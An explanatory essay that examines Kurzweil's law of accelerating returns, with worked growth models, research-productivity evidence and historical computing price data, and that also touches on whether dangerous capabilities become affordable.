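# Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, and whether dangerous capabilities become cheap and available at an exponential rate

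## What does the law of accelerating returns claim?

The law of accelerating returns is the hypothesis that technology improves exponentially, by a constant factor in each unit of time, because people use each generation of tools to build the next. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who proposed it, has used it to forecast when particular advances will happen. His best-known forecasts are that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people conversing with it in text cannot tell it from a human, and that humans will merge with their machines around 2045, in what he calls the Singularity.

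Kurzweil (born 1948) made his name in pattern recognition, with early systems for reading print in any font and for recognising speech, and later joined Google. He was already reasoning from prices in 1991, years before he announced the law. In an interview that year, recounted in TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil's 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today*, he expected a gradual "price/performance revolution" in electronics to make digital speech, music and pictures affordable. Kurzweil recalls in *The Singularity Is Near* that over the following years he collected data on information technologies and fitted models to them. He announced the law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), argued for it at length in a 2001 essay, built *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) on it and restated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

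Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that progress speeds up because each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which help to create the next stage. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, which adds a second layer of growth (he gives equations for both). Any single method of solving a problem, which he calls a paradigm, eventually reaches its limits, and then another takes over. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until any smaller tube could not hold a vacuum. By then transistors already had a market in portable radios.

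Others described accelerating progress before Kurzweil. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of computer science, about progress so rapid that it seemed to approach a "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design their own successors. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, took up the word singularity in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) and in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. The roboticist Hans Moravec came closest to Kurzweil's method in *Mind Children* (1988), where he extended the trend in computer chips back to older machines and forward to intelligent robots. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) credits von Neumann with the idea that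 progress is exponential. Ulam's report describes acceleration and a singularity but gives no rate, which Kurzweil's law adds.

### Kinds of growth

"Exponential" often serves as a loose word for "fast". The table follows five quantities that all start at 1 and grow in different ways.

| Step | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
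| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 2 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 3 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 2.1 billion | 6 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 9.2 billion billion | infinite | 15.4 |

Linear growth adds a constant amount at each step. Exponential growth multiplies by a constant factor, so its doubling time never changes. In double exponential growth, the growth rate also grows exponentially. The quantity in the fourth column doubles once in the first step, twice in the second and four times in the third. Hyperbolic growth looks slow for the longest time, but each doubling takes half as long as the one before (three steps, then one and a half, then three quarters), so the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. Logistic growth, the S-curve, begins almost exactly like exponential growth, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

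Kurzweil claims that technological progress is exponential and that growth in computing is double exponential. Neither kind of growth ever reaches infinity, so in *The Singularity is Nearer* he describes "singularity" as a metaphor for change too radical for present-day minds to follow.

Nearly all his charts use a logarithmic scale, on which the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth is a straight line on this scale, double exponential growth bends upward, and logistic growth starts straight before it flattens. The scale makes growth rates easy to read, but it does not help much in distinguishing exponential growth from the early part of logistic growth, as the first few rows of the table suggest.

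On a linear scale, an exponential curve seems to have a "knee" where it turns upward. In 2005 Kurzweil thought that technology was beginning to reach it, and in 2024 he dated the sharply steepening part of the curve to the early 2020s. A pure exponential has no such point, since stretching the vertical axis moves the bend. Kurzweil defines the knee as the stage at which a trend becomes noticeable, so its position depends on the observer.

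Observers do get this wrong, and this is the best part of Kurzweil's case against what he calls the "intuitive linear" view. The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress* gives the example of the Human Genome Project, which had collected 1 percent of the genome halfway through its planned fifteen years. At that average pace, the rest would have taken about 700 years. But the amount of data was doubling every year, and seven doublings turn 1 percent into 128 percent, so the project finished early.

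Moore's law is the most famous exponential in technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, projected that the number of components on an integrated circuit (a chip) would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Kurzweil prefers to track price-performance, the performance that a fixed sum of money buys, such as calculations per second per $1,000. Price-performance can improve faster than the component count because smaller components also run faster. In an endnote to the 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated that the cost of one transistor cycle was halving about every thirteen months, while the component count took two years to double. Price-performance also lets him put a chip on the same chart as an electromechanical calculator, and so present Moore's law as only the fifth in a series of computing paradigms.

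### Three versions of the law

Kurzweil states his law at three different strengths, and all three appear together in Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*.

The narrowest version of the claim is about computing power per dollar. In 2004 Kurzweil wrote that its doubling time had been three years at the beginning of the twentieth century and two years around 1950, and had since fallen to about one year. This shortening of the doubling time is what makes the growth double exponential. Twenty years later he gives a doubling time of about sixteen months and reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. The two figures are consistent, since 11,200 is about thirteen and a half doublings, which would take eighteen years at that rate. This is still rapid exponential growth, but it is slower than the rate he reported in 2004.

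A broader version of the law covers every information technology, including computer memory, communications and DNA sequencing. In an interview with the Computer History Museum (2013), Kurzweil extended it to "anything where you can measure the information content of a technology". His 2024 book also defines the law in terms of information technologies, which it says become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. One of its examples is the cost of sequencing a human genome, which had fallen by about 99.997 percent since 2005, or by a factor of roughly 33,000. The weak point is the definition of an information technology. If the term means whatever turns out to improve exponentially, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. Testing the claim requires fixing the list of technologies before looking at their prices.

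In its strongest form, the law "applies to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process", as Kurzweil wrote in 2001. He counts biological evolution as one such process and technology as its continuation. He claims that "order" grows exponentially in these processes, and defines order as how well information fits a purpose. He gives no unit for order, and counting bits would not measure it, because he allows that a simpler theory may have more order than a complicated one.

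Evidence for the narrow version does not support the others. Computing could become a million times cheaper while houses, surgery and steel improved by a few percent a year, and the first version would be true and the third false. Kurzweil's recent wording is more modest in this respect than it used to be, though in his 2024 book he still claims that the law drives exponential improvement in a very wide range of measures of human well-being.

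### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted number depends on the strongest version of the law. He wrote in 2001 that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at "today's rate".

The sum is easy to redo. Let technology advance in 2000 at a rate of one year of progress per calendar year. If the rate doubles every ten years, then after *t* years it stands at 2^(*t*/10), and the progress of the whole century is the area under that curve from 0 to 100:

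(10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

Kurzweil's larger figure can be reproduced by crediting each whole decade with the rate of progress reached only at its end. The first decade then counts as ten years at double speed, the second as ten years at four times the speed, and the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460. He does not spell out this step, but it also reproduces his other figures, including his claim that a century of progress will take only 25 years and the claim in Kurzweil (2005), *Kurzweil's Law*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, that the next 90 years will match the last 10,000.

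| Period | Kurzweil's figure (years of progress) | Each decade at its closing rate | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twentieth century | 20 (25 in the 2001 essay) | 20 | 14 |
| Next 25 years | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Next 90 years | 10,000 | 10,220 | 7,400 |
| Twenty-first century | 20,000 | 20,460 | 14,800 |

The shortcut inflates the totals by 40 or 50 percent but barely changes the ratio between the centuries. On either count, the twenty-first century has about a thousand times the progress of the twentieth, which follows directly from ten doublings multiplying the rate by 1,024. If the acceleration is itself accelerating, as Kurzweil adds in a parenthesis, the true total would be higher than the smooth curve gives.

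Another misreading is that the time needed for a fixed amount of progress keeps halving. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years and the twenty after that only seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess continues the halving and finds that after fifteen rounds, about 27 years later, all the change of the twentieth century fits into eight hours. He blames this absurd result on exponential growth, but endless halving is hyperbolic growth. If the rate of progress instead grows exponentially, doubling every decade, successive batches of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The fifteenth takes about eleven months, which is still hard to believe but far longer than eight hours.

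The more serious difficulty is what a "year of progress" means. *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), points out that Kurzweil's figure implies growth of 7 percent a year, and that at that rate the decade from 1992 to 2002 contains as much progress as all earlier human history. Kurzweil could reply that the doublings used to be slower, which gives the past more weight, but even if the rate had doubled only every twenty years before 1992, that decade would still contain half as much progress as everything before it.

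The sum only makes sense if a year of progress is a quantity that can be added up and that meant the same thing in 1900 as in 2000. Kurzweil's proposed unit is the paradigm shift. His evidence is that a major innovation such as the printing press took around a century to spread, while mobile phones and the web took a few years. But the time an invention takes to spread doesn't measure how much progress it brings, and there is no agreed way to decide which innovations count as one shift each. Economic output is easier to work with. A discussion at Econlib (2005), an economics site, treated the doubling as a claim about productivity, which can be tested. On that reading, if productivity grew by 3.5 percent a year in the decade to 2005, it should grow by 7 percent a year in the decade to 2015 and by 14 percent a year in the decade to 2025.

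The amount of progress in computing depends on the unit used to measure it, so computing does not settle the matter. If computing per dollar doubles every year for a century, the total gain measured in calculations is roughly 10^30 times the first year's gain, but measured in doublings it is exactly a hundred years of progress in a hundred years. Neither measure produces the figure of 20,000, which rests entirely on the assumption that a quantity called the rate of progress doubles every decade.

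### Why the claim matters for danger

Kurzweil used the 25-year figure in an argument about safety. A Nobel laureate on a panel with him had dismissed worries about self-replicating nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines that copy themselves) because it was a hundred years off. Kurzweil agreed that it would take a hundred years of progress at the then-current rate, but argued that accelerating progress would fit this into 25 calendar years. On the smooth curve it would take 30, so correcting his arithmetic adds only five years, but the laureate may have been right if the doubling itself is wrong.

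Kurzweil also expected dangerous technology to reach more people. In the same essay he wrote that the means to create pathogens more dangerous than nuclear weapons already existed in sophisticated laboratories and would soon exist in "a routine college bioengineering lab". The computer scientist Bill Joy shared this worry. Kurzweil thought extremist groups, or one clever individual, might misuse nanotechnology. In the 2024 book he again warns of accidental and deliberate misuse, though he has always expected the benefits to outweigh the harm.

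How soon individuals could afford a capability depends heavily on how fast its price falls. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion today, which a state or a very large company could pay. Its price would have to halve between sixteen and seventeen times to reach $10,000, which many individuals could pay. That would take about 22 years at Kurzweil's latest rate for computing, one halving every sixteen months, but about 83 years with a halving every five years. So if the law holds for the technology in question, at roughly the speed of computing, individuals may be able to afford within a few decades what only a state or a very large company can afford now.

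The argument that falling prices will lead to more harm depends on three separate claims: the price of a dangerous capability falls exponentially, more people gain the capability as a result, and more harm follows. Even the strongest version of Kurzweil's law covers only the first. People who can afford a dangerous technology may still be unable to use it, and many people who are able to do harm never try.

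## Does Kurzweil's argument show that progress must be exponential?

Kurzweil observed that computing had grown exponentially and proposed a cause, which lets him forecast exponential growth for decades and technologies he has no data on. His argument has three premises: better tools help make better tools, investment grows as a technology becomes more cost-effective, and new paradigms replace exhausted ones, so successive S-curves form one continuing exponential.

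The usual objection to an exponential forecast is that growth runs out of resources, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run short of food. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on nearly unbounded resources, namely the growing stock of tools, human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but based on his models, he expects computation to reach that limit only after this century.

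### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil expressed feedback and investment in a small model of computing. In it, V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *t* is time. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Here a and b are constants. Substituting aW for V gives dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own size. The solution is exponential growth, W = W₀e^(abt), with a constant doubling time of 0.69/(ab).

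The argument doesn't fix a or b, so it doesn't imply any particular speed. In *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that software development productivity was doubling about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. Programmers use better tools to make better tools, just as chip designers do, but by his estimates this feedback was six times slower in software.

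Kurzweil's data seemed to show the doubling time for computing getting shorter. To explain this, he let spending on computation, N, grow exponentially as well, at a rate g. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to both spending and computing power:

N = N₀e^(gt)

dW/dt = bNV

The growth rate of knowledge is then abN, which rises exponentially along with spending, and the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(abN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

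This is a true double exponential, with an exponential function inside the exponent.

The 2001 essay gives a different solution. Apart from a constant factor, it has the form (C^(mt))^(nt), which Kurzweil calls a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals C^(mnt²), and its growth rate rises only linearly. If the quantity is growing by 10 percent a year in year 10, it will be growing by 20 percent in year 20 and 40 percent in year 40. Each doubling of the growth rate takes twice as long as the one before, whereas in a double exponential every doubling takes the same time.

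The mistake hardly affects his forecasts, because he did not use this expression to draw his curve. The formula that he fitted to twentieth-century machines gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11),

which does have the form of the correct solution. Its doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000, and would reach about four months in 2100.

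The fitted formula is also hard to reconcile with actual spending. The model assumes that the growth rate of computing power rises exactly as fast as spending on computation. Since the growth rate in the formula rises 3.4-fold per century, or by about 1.2 percent a year, spending should also have grown by only 1.2 percent a year. Spending on chip research alone has grown several times faster than that since the 1970s. If knowledge responded to spending and computing power as the model assumes, computers should have improved much faster than they did.

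### How strong does the feedback have to be?

The equation V = aW needs little defence, because knowledge has no natural unit and we can choose to measure it by the computing power it makes possible. The conclusion then depends on Kurzweil's assumption that twice as much computing power produces new knowledge twice as fast. He gives no separate evidence for this. If later discoveries are harder than earlier ones, doubling computing power might speed up discovery by only 50 percent.

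A more general model allows for this:

dW/dt = kW^p

The exponent p measures the strength of the feedback, and in Kurzweil's model p = 1. The table shows four versions that all start at W = 1 and initially grow by 10 percent a year (k = 0.1).

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 12 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 90 | 30 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
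| 100 | 36 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

W grows exponentially only when p = 1. When p is below 1, growth is polynomial, which means that W eventually grows like a fixed power of time (*t*² for p = 0.5 and *t*^10 for p = 0.9). When p is above 1, W reaches infinity in a finite time.

Better tools help to make better tools in every column of the table, so the feedback that Kurzweil describes can be real without making progress exponential. It would also be hard to tell the cases apart using a short record. After twenty years, the results for p = 0.9 and p = 1 differ by less than a fifth, but after a century they differ by a factor of more than twenty.

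Kurzweil calls his version conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. A better circuit and a better processor design, for example, together give more than the sum of their separate gains. This is a reason to think p could be above 1, but the argument implies more than Kurzweil predicts. If every new idea multiplied computing power by a fixed factor, and ideas arrived in proportion to computing power, then computing power in the model would become infinite at a definite date.

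Growing investment can produce exponential growth even when the feedback is weak. Suppose dW/dt = kNW^p, with p below 1 and effort N growing at rate g. The growth rate of W is then kN/W^(1−p), which stays constant only if N grows as fast as W^(1−p). W therefore settles into exponential growth at the rate g/(1 − p). With p = 0.8 and effort growing by 7 percent a year, W grows by 35 percent a year.

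This kind of exponential growth lasts only as long as the inputs keep growing. If a technology doubles every two years with p = 0.8 and effort then stays constant, the doubling time rises to about 3.4 years after ten years and about 7.5 years after forty. The technology never stops improving, but extending the original exponential for forty years would overestimate it by a factor of more than a thousand.

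### The effort behind Moore's law

Economists have data that bear on the value of p. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tests an assumption common in economic models, that a technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people working on it. In Kurzweil's model with growing investment, the growth rate is proportional to N, so the paper also tests his model if N stands for research effort.

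"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress by the number of transistors on a chip and treats its growth as constant, at 35 percent a year (a doubling every two years). To measure effort, it adds up the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divides the total by the average income of college-educated men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

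By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 percent a year, while the growth rate of transistor counts per chip did not rise. If the growth rate had risen in proportion to effort, transistor counts would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014. The version of the study published in the *American Economic Review* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) keeps the figure of "more than 18 times".

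These numbers put p at about 0.8 for Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues describe diminishing returns with a parameter β, which equals 1 − p, and estimate it at about 0.2 (6.8 divided by 35). Effort rose 8-fold on their narrowest industry-wide measure of spending and 26-fold on their broadest. The same arithmetic then gives a p between 0.78 and 0.86. Some of the extra researchers may have duplicated one another's work. If that halved the growth of useful effort, which Bloom and colleagues regard as an extreme adjustment, p would rise to about 0.9.

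The estimate already includes the help researchers got from better tools. Chip designers in 2014 had far more powerful computers than those of 1971, yet each dollar of research, adjusted for wages, produced about one eighteenth as much proportional improvement. Kurzweil's feedback was present in this industry, but it wasn't strong enough to sustain exponential growth without a steady increase in research effort.

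Critics have questioned both the data and the measure. The blog Nintil points out that Intel dominates the spending figures, so the decline might only reflect Intel becoming less efficient. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel's research budget grew 6.7-fold, while its rival AMD's grew only 2.4-fold. Nintil redid the calculation without Intel, using only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the firms that supply its kind of equipment. The result held, with effective research effort still rising about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015.

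A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring progress in doublings. It argues that going from 32 million to 64 million times the density of 1970 should be expected to take more researchers than the first doubling did, because the absolute gain is enormously larger. Measured by absolute gains, progress became much easier over the 43 years of the study. Density rose about 3 million-fold with 18 times the effort, so by the end each researcher was adding about 165,000 times as many transistors as in 1971.

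Both descriptions are correct, and both follow from p = 0.8. Because p is positive but below 1, better technology raised the absolute gain per researcher, but not by enough to keep the percentage gain constant. Nintil quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks that constant progress from exponentially growing inputs should have been the default expectation. If he is right, nothing has gone wrong with research, but Kurzweil's assumption of p = 1 was never a natural starting point.

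Moore's law is also the most favourable case for Kurzweil in the study. The estimates of β are 3.4 for the American economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. These make p negative, which means that even the absolute gain from a given effort shrinks as the technology improves. The few exceptions are research on cotton yields, which became more productive on one of two measures, and some cancer research, which did so for about a decade after 1975.

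Kurzweil might answer that returns diminish within each paradigm but that new paradigms make up for this. Bloom and colleagues considered this possibility, with steam power giving way to electricity and later to semiconductors. If new fields made up for the decline in old ones, research productivity should hold steady across the economy. They found that it had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, while research effort had risen 23-fold. Measures of productivity for a whole economy are rougher than transistor counts, but new fields would have to contribute far more than these figures show for the argument to hold.

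### Does a new paradigm always arrive?

A chain of S-curves does not have to form an exponential. Suppose each new paradigm reaches a ceiling a thousand times higher than the last, and a new one takes over every twenty years. Overall performance then doubles about every two years. If the interval grows to thirty years, then forty, then fifty, growth slows, even though every paradigm still has a successor. Kurzweil's conclusion therefore requires new paradigms to arrive often enough and bring large enough improvements.

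Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing, and so four successful transitions: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. If we start with no idea how often such transitions succeed, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of probability, gives the next one a five in six chance. Even this estimate is generous, because people study computing's record for its successful transitions. If every transition had a 50% chance of success, one technology in sixteen would still get through four in a row.

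Particle accelerators are the best parallel outside computing. The Livingston curve, which the physicist Enrico Fermi first presented in 1954, plots their energy over time. In *Big and Small*, the radio astronomer Ron Ekers (2009) describes how each type of accelerator since 1930 improved exponentially until it reached a ceiling and physicists introduced another. Over sixty years, energy rose by a factor of ten billion, doubling every 1.8 years. An observer in 1990 could have drawn a chart much like Kurzweil's, with successive technologies on one straight line.

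That pace did not last. The Large Hadron Collider, at the European laboratory CERN, began colliding protons in 2009, and nobody has built a more powerful accelerator since. Its operators nearly doubled its beam energy between 2010 and 2022, whereas the old trend would have raised it about a hundredfold. Physicists still have designs for larger machines, but such machines have become extremely expensive.

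Ekers's account of how "big science" developed helps explain this. Individual researchers once paid for their own equipment, then institutes took over, then nations, and finally groups of nations. Each step removed a limit on resources, but an international project has no larger sponsor to turn to. The growth of accelerators therefore depended on growing budgets as well as new designs, much as Moore's law depended on growing research effort.

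Ekers draws on the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who held that when a field's exponential growth reaches a ceiling, the field may become chaotic, die out, or grow again through a new technology or way of organising itself. Ekers concludes, though he admits he is simplifying, that all active fields are still growing exponentially because those that stopped doing so have died. A survey of thriving technologies would then make exponential growth look more dependable than it is, because it would leave out the failures. Ekers also mentions the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that used bronze gears to predict eclipses. The technology behind it disappeared for about a thousand years.

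Kurzweil argues that a new paradigm will succeed the old one because people look harder for a replacement as the old one's limits become apparent. In 2001 he could point to dozens of projects on three-dimensional computing, his candidate for the sixth paradigm, some with small working systems. This is good evidence that someone will look for a replacement, but finding one depends on physics and cost as well as effort.

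Kurzweil has conceded much of this himself. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) accepted that extending an exponential trend is valid only if the necessary paradigms "are available and will not saturate". The forecast therefore depends on examining each candidate technology. The historian Bess compares exponential trends to a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles rapidly until it uses up its fuel or blows it apart. Kurzweil could agree that any single paradigm will run out and reply that another will follow, but by his own account he would have to show that a suitable one exists.

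Lanier argued that an established technology can become locked in by the systems built around it. Kurzweil accepted that transport had levelled off at the top of an S-curve, but he blamed weak demand, since communication had replaced much of the need to travel. He added that the internet kept expanding despite its own vast infrastructure. His explanation may be right, and he expected new paradigms in transport eventually. But if weak demand can keep a technology on a plateau, the law does not guarantee exponential progress in any given technology.

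### Growing complexity

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, raised a related objection in a 2011 article with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need increasingly specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress, an effect they called the "complexity brake". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out how the argument applied to AI. Human-level AI requires software as well as fast hardware, and developers can obtain the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science.

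The NESS (2010), a sceptics' blog, had made a similar point with speech recognition. It suggested, as an illustration, that in some fields each 1 percent improvement might be ten times harder than the last. If tools double in power every year, they become ten times more powerful every 3.3 years, so researchers would gain another 1 percent in that time. Progress would be linear even though the tools improved exponentially. This problem did not affect the genome project for most of its course, because ordinary stretches of DNA are about equally hard to read. But the most repetitive parts, about 8 percent of the genome, were so much harder that researchers did not publish a complete sequence until 2022.

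The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, reported that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had dramatically improved speech recognition, mainly through larger networks and more data. This looks much like one of Kurzweil's paradigm shifts, with cheaper computing making a new method practical. It also weakens Allen's objection as applied to AI, since engineers made these advances without first working out how the brain understands speech. A complexity brake on neuroscience need not slow AI if developers can make progress without understanding the brain.

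In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil had already argued that the brain's design must be simpler than the brain, because the genome contains it. In his reply to Kelly, he put the compressed genome at 30 to 100 million bytes and concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks engineers must specify every connection. But it doesn't show that the design is easy to understand, since a short set of instructions can take a very long time to decipher.

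### If machines do the research

Kurzweil's stronger reply to the evidence of diminishing returns is that people will not have to do the research forever. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, for whom a year would be like a millennium.

If computers could do all the work of chip research, research effort on a constant budget would grow in proportion to computing power. In the estimate for Moore's law, that would add 1 to the feedback exponent, raising it from about 0.8 to about 1.8, well above the value at which growth becomes faster than exponential. This calculation is fragile because it assumes that computers can replace everything the research budget buys, including laboratories and test production lines. If building and testing new chips still took months, faster thinking would help less and less.

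Walsh doubts that such a runaway would happen, although in 2016 he expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He argues that a system can be good at a task without being able to improve its own ability to learn. Deep learning had made computers better at recognising speech, for example, but people still had to design better learning methods. This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but it could stop being true as AI systems do more of the research.

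Walsh also argues that improvements may shrink. If the first upgrade raises a system's intelligence by half, and each later upgrade adds half as much as the one before, the system never exceeds twice its original intelligence. Assuming that gains halve each time is much stronger than assuming p below 1, under which growth slows but has no ceiling. Walsh offers halving gains as a possibility and gives no measurements to show that AI research behaves this way, though he says AI systems have so far tended to show diminishing returns.

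Some problems will stay hard even for much faster machines. If adding one item to a problem doubles the work of solving it, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items in the same time. Walsh acknowledges that AI often avoids this difficulty with heuristics, methods that usually find a good answer without checking every possibility, but he expects even these to fail on some problems. How much this would hold back technology depends on how often progress requires an exact solution to such a problem.

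## Has computing followed the curve Kurzweil drew?

The main evidence for the narrow version of the law is a chart of twentieth-century computing. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted 49 "famous calculators and computers" by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars. They range from the tabulators of the 1890 US census, through relay, vacuum-tube and transistor machines, to the personal computers of the late 1990s. The points curve upward on a logarithmic scale, and from this curve Kurzweil derived a doubling time that shrank from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2000.

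The essay gives no rule for choosing the machines other than their fame. The source list for the 2005 version of the chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, cites magazine timelines, online museums, an army history and Hans Moravec's data, but doesn't give a rule either. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), an investor's blog post with an updated chart, describes each dot as the best price-performance of its day. That would be a sensible rule, but a famous machine may not meet it.

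The computer scientist Jaron Lanier saw Kurzweil present his charts in 2000 and suspected him of "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fitted the curves he wanted. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2001), Lanier pointed out that a pessimist could plot Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and a few failed Mars missions, then conclude that space exploration was ending. Kurzweil replied that his trends became clearer as he added more points, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that a device from 1901, or even 1995, could compete with those of 2001.

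Almost any selection of machines would produce a rising line, so the rise shows only that computers improved. The selection could still determine whether the line curves smoothly upward, as Kurzweil claims, or stays flat for decades and then turns steep.

### Larger data sets

The economist William Nordhaus assembled a much larger collection, covering 253 devices, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He estimated the cost of a standard amount of calculation on each device, including operating costs. His unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850, when it was done by hand, and 2006.

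Early machines could only add, while those of 2006 ran flight simulators and weather models, so Nordhaus had to link several different tests into one index. Because an index built this way might drift, he checked it by having a personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person. The figure from the index was 410 billion, which is very close over such a large range.

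The table converts Nordhaus's rates of price decline into doubling times for price-performance and compares them with the average doubling times in Kurzweil's fitted formula.

| Period | Nordhaus: price decline per year (logarithmic) | Nordhaus: doubling time | Kurzweil's formula: doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
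| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Nordhaus's data and the formula agree well over the whole period, with about 41 doublings in the data and 38 in the formula. But the data don't show steady acceleration. Progress slowed for four decades, more than tripled its pace after 1985, and then perhaps slowed again, though the last change is too small to distinguish from noise. Nordhaus could not explain the slow progress in the 1960s and 1970s.

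The larger disagreement concerns the years before 1945. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time implies that price-performance rose about 10,000-fold between 1910 and 1950. Nordhaus's trend lines imply a rise of about twelvefold, nearly all of it after a sharp break that he dates to around 1944. His early data are poor. He found 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Still, estimates for the same early machine differ by a factor of three at most, while the two implied increases differ by a factor of several hundred. Some of that gap may come from operating costs, which mattered a lot when each calculator needed a clerk. Lanier's suspicion therefore has some force for the early part of the chart, where a smooth curve seems to depend on which machines one includes and how one prices them.

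Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the bend directly. They used six data series covering storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, each measured with and without cost. Five of the six reach back to the nineteenth century. They added a machine to a series only if no earlier one had matched it, so they chose the data points by a fixed rule.

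They then fitted a family of curves with a shape parameter that makes the curve exponential at zero and hyperbolic below zero. The best-fitting value was below zero in all six series, by a statistically significant amount. The researchers who compiled the data had fitted exponential curves, which are straight lines on a logarithmic scale. The new result corrects those fits and supports Kurzweil's claim that doubling times had been shrinking.

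The data do not single out Kurzweil's curve. Nagy and colleagues also fitted a double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break, and compared the fits using a score that penalises extra parameters. The joined pair scored better than the hyperbolic curve in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbolic curve in four, but the differences were too small to settle a ranking. All these curves are close together over the historical period and diverge widely after it. The data come from a collection published in 2006, so they provide very little evidence about what happened after 2000.

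### The formula against today's hardware

The formula that Kurzweil fitted to his machines, 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11), does make a definite prediction for the years since then. For 2000 the inner power is simply 3.4, so the result is 10^(20.4 − 11), or 10^9.4. The same calculation for other years gives this:

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
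| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 (2.5 billion) | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 | 0.9 years |
| 2026 | 10^17.0 | 0.9 years |

Kurzweil put the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The formula passes that figure late in 2023, the year he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing capacity.

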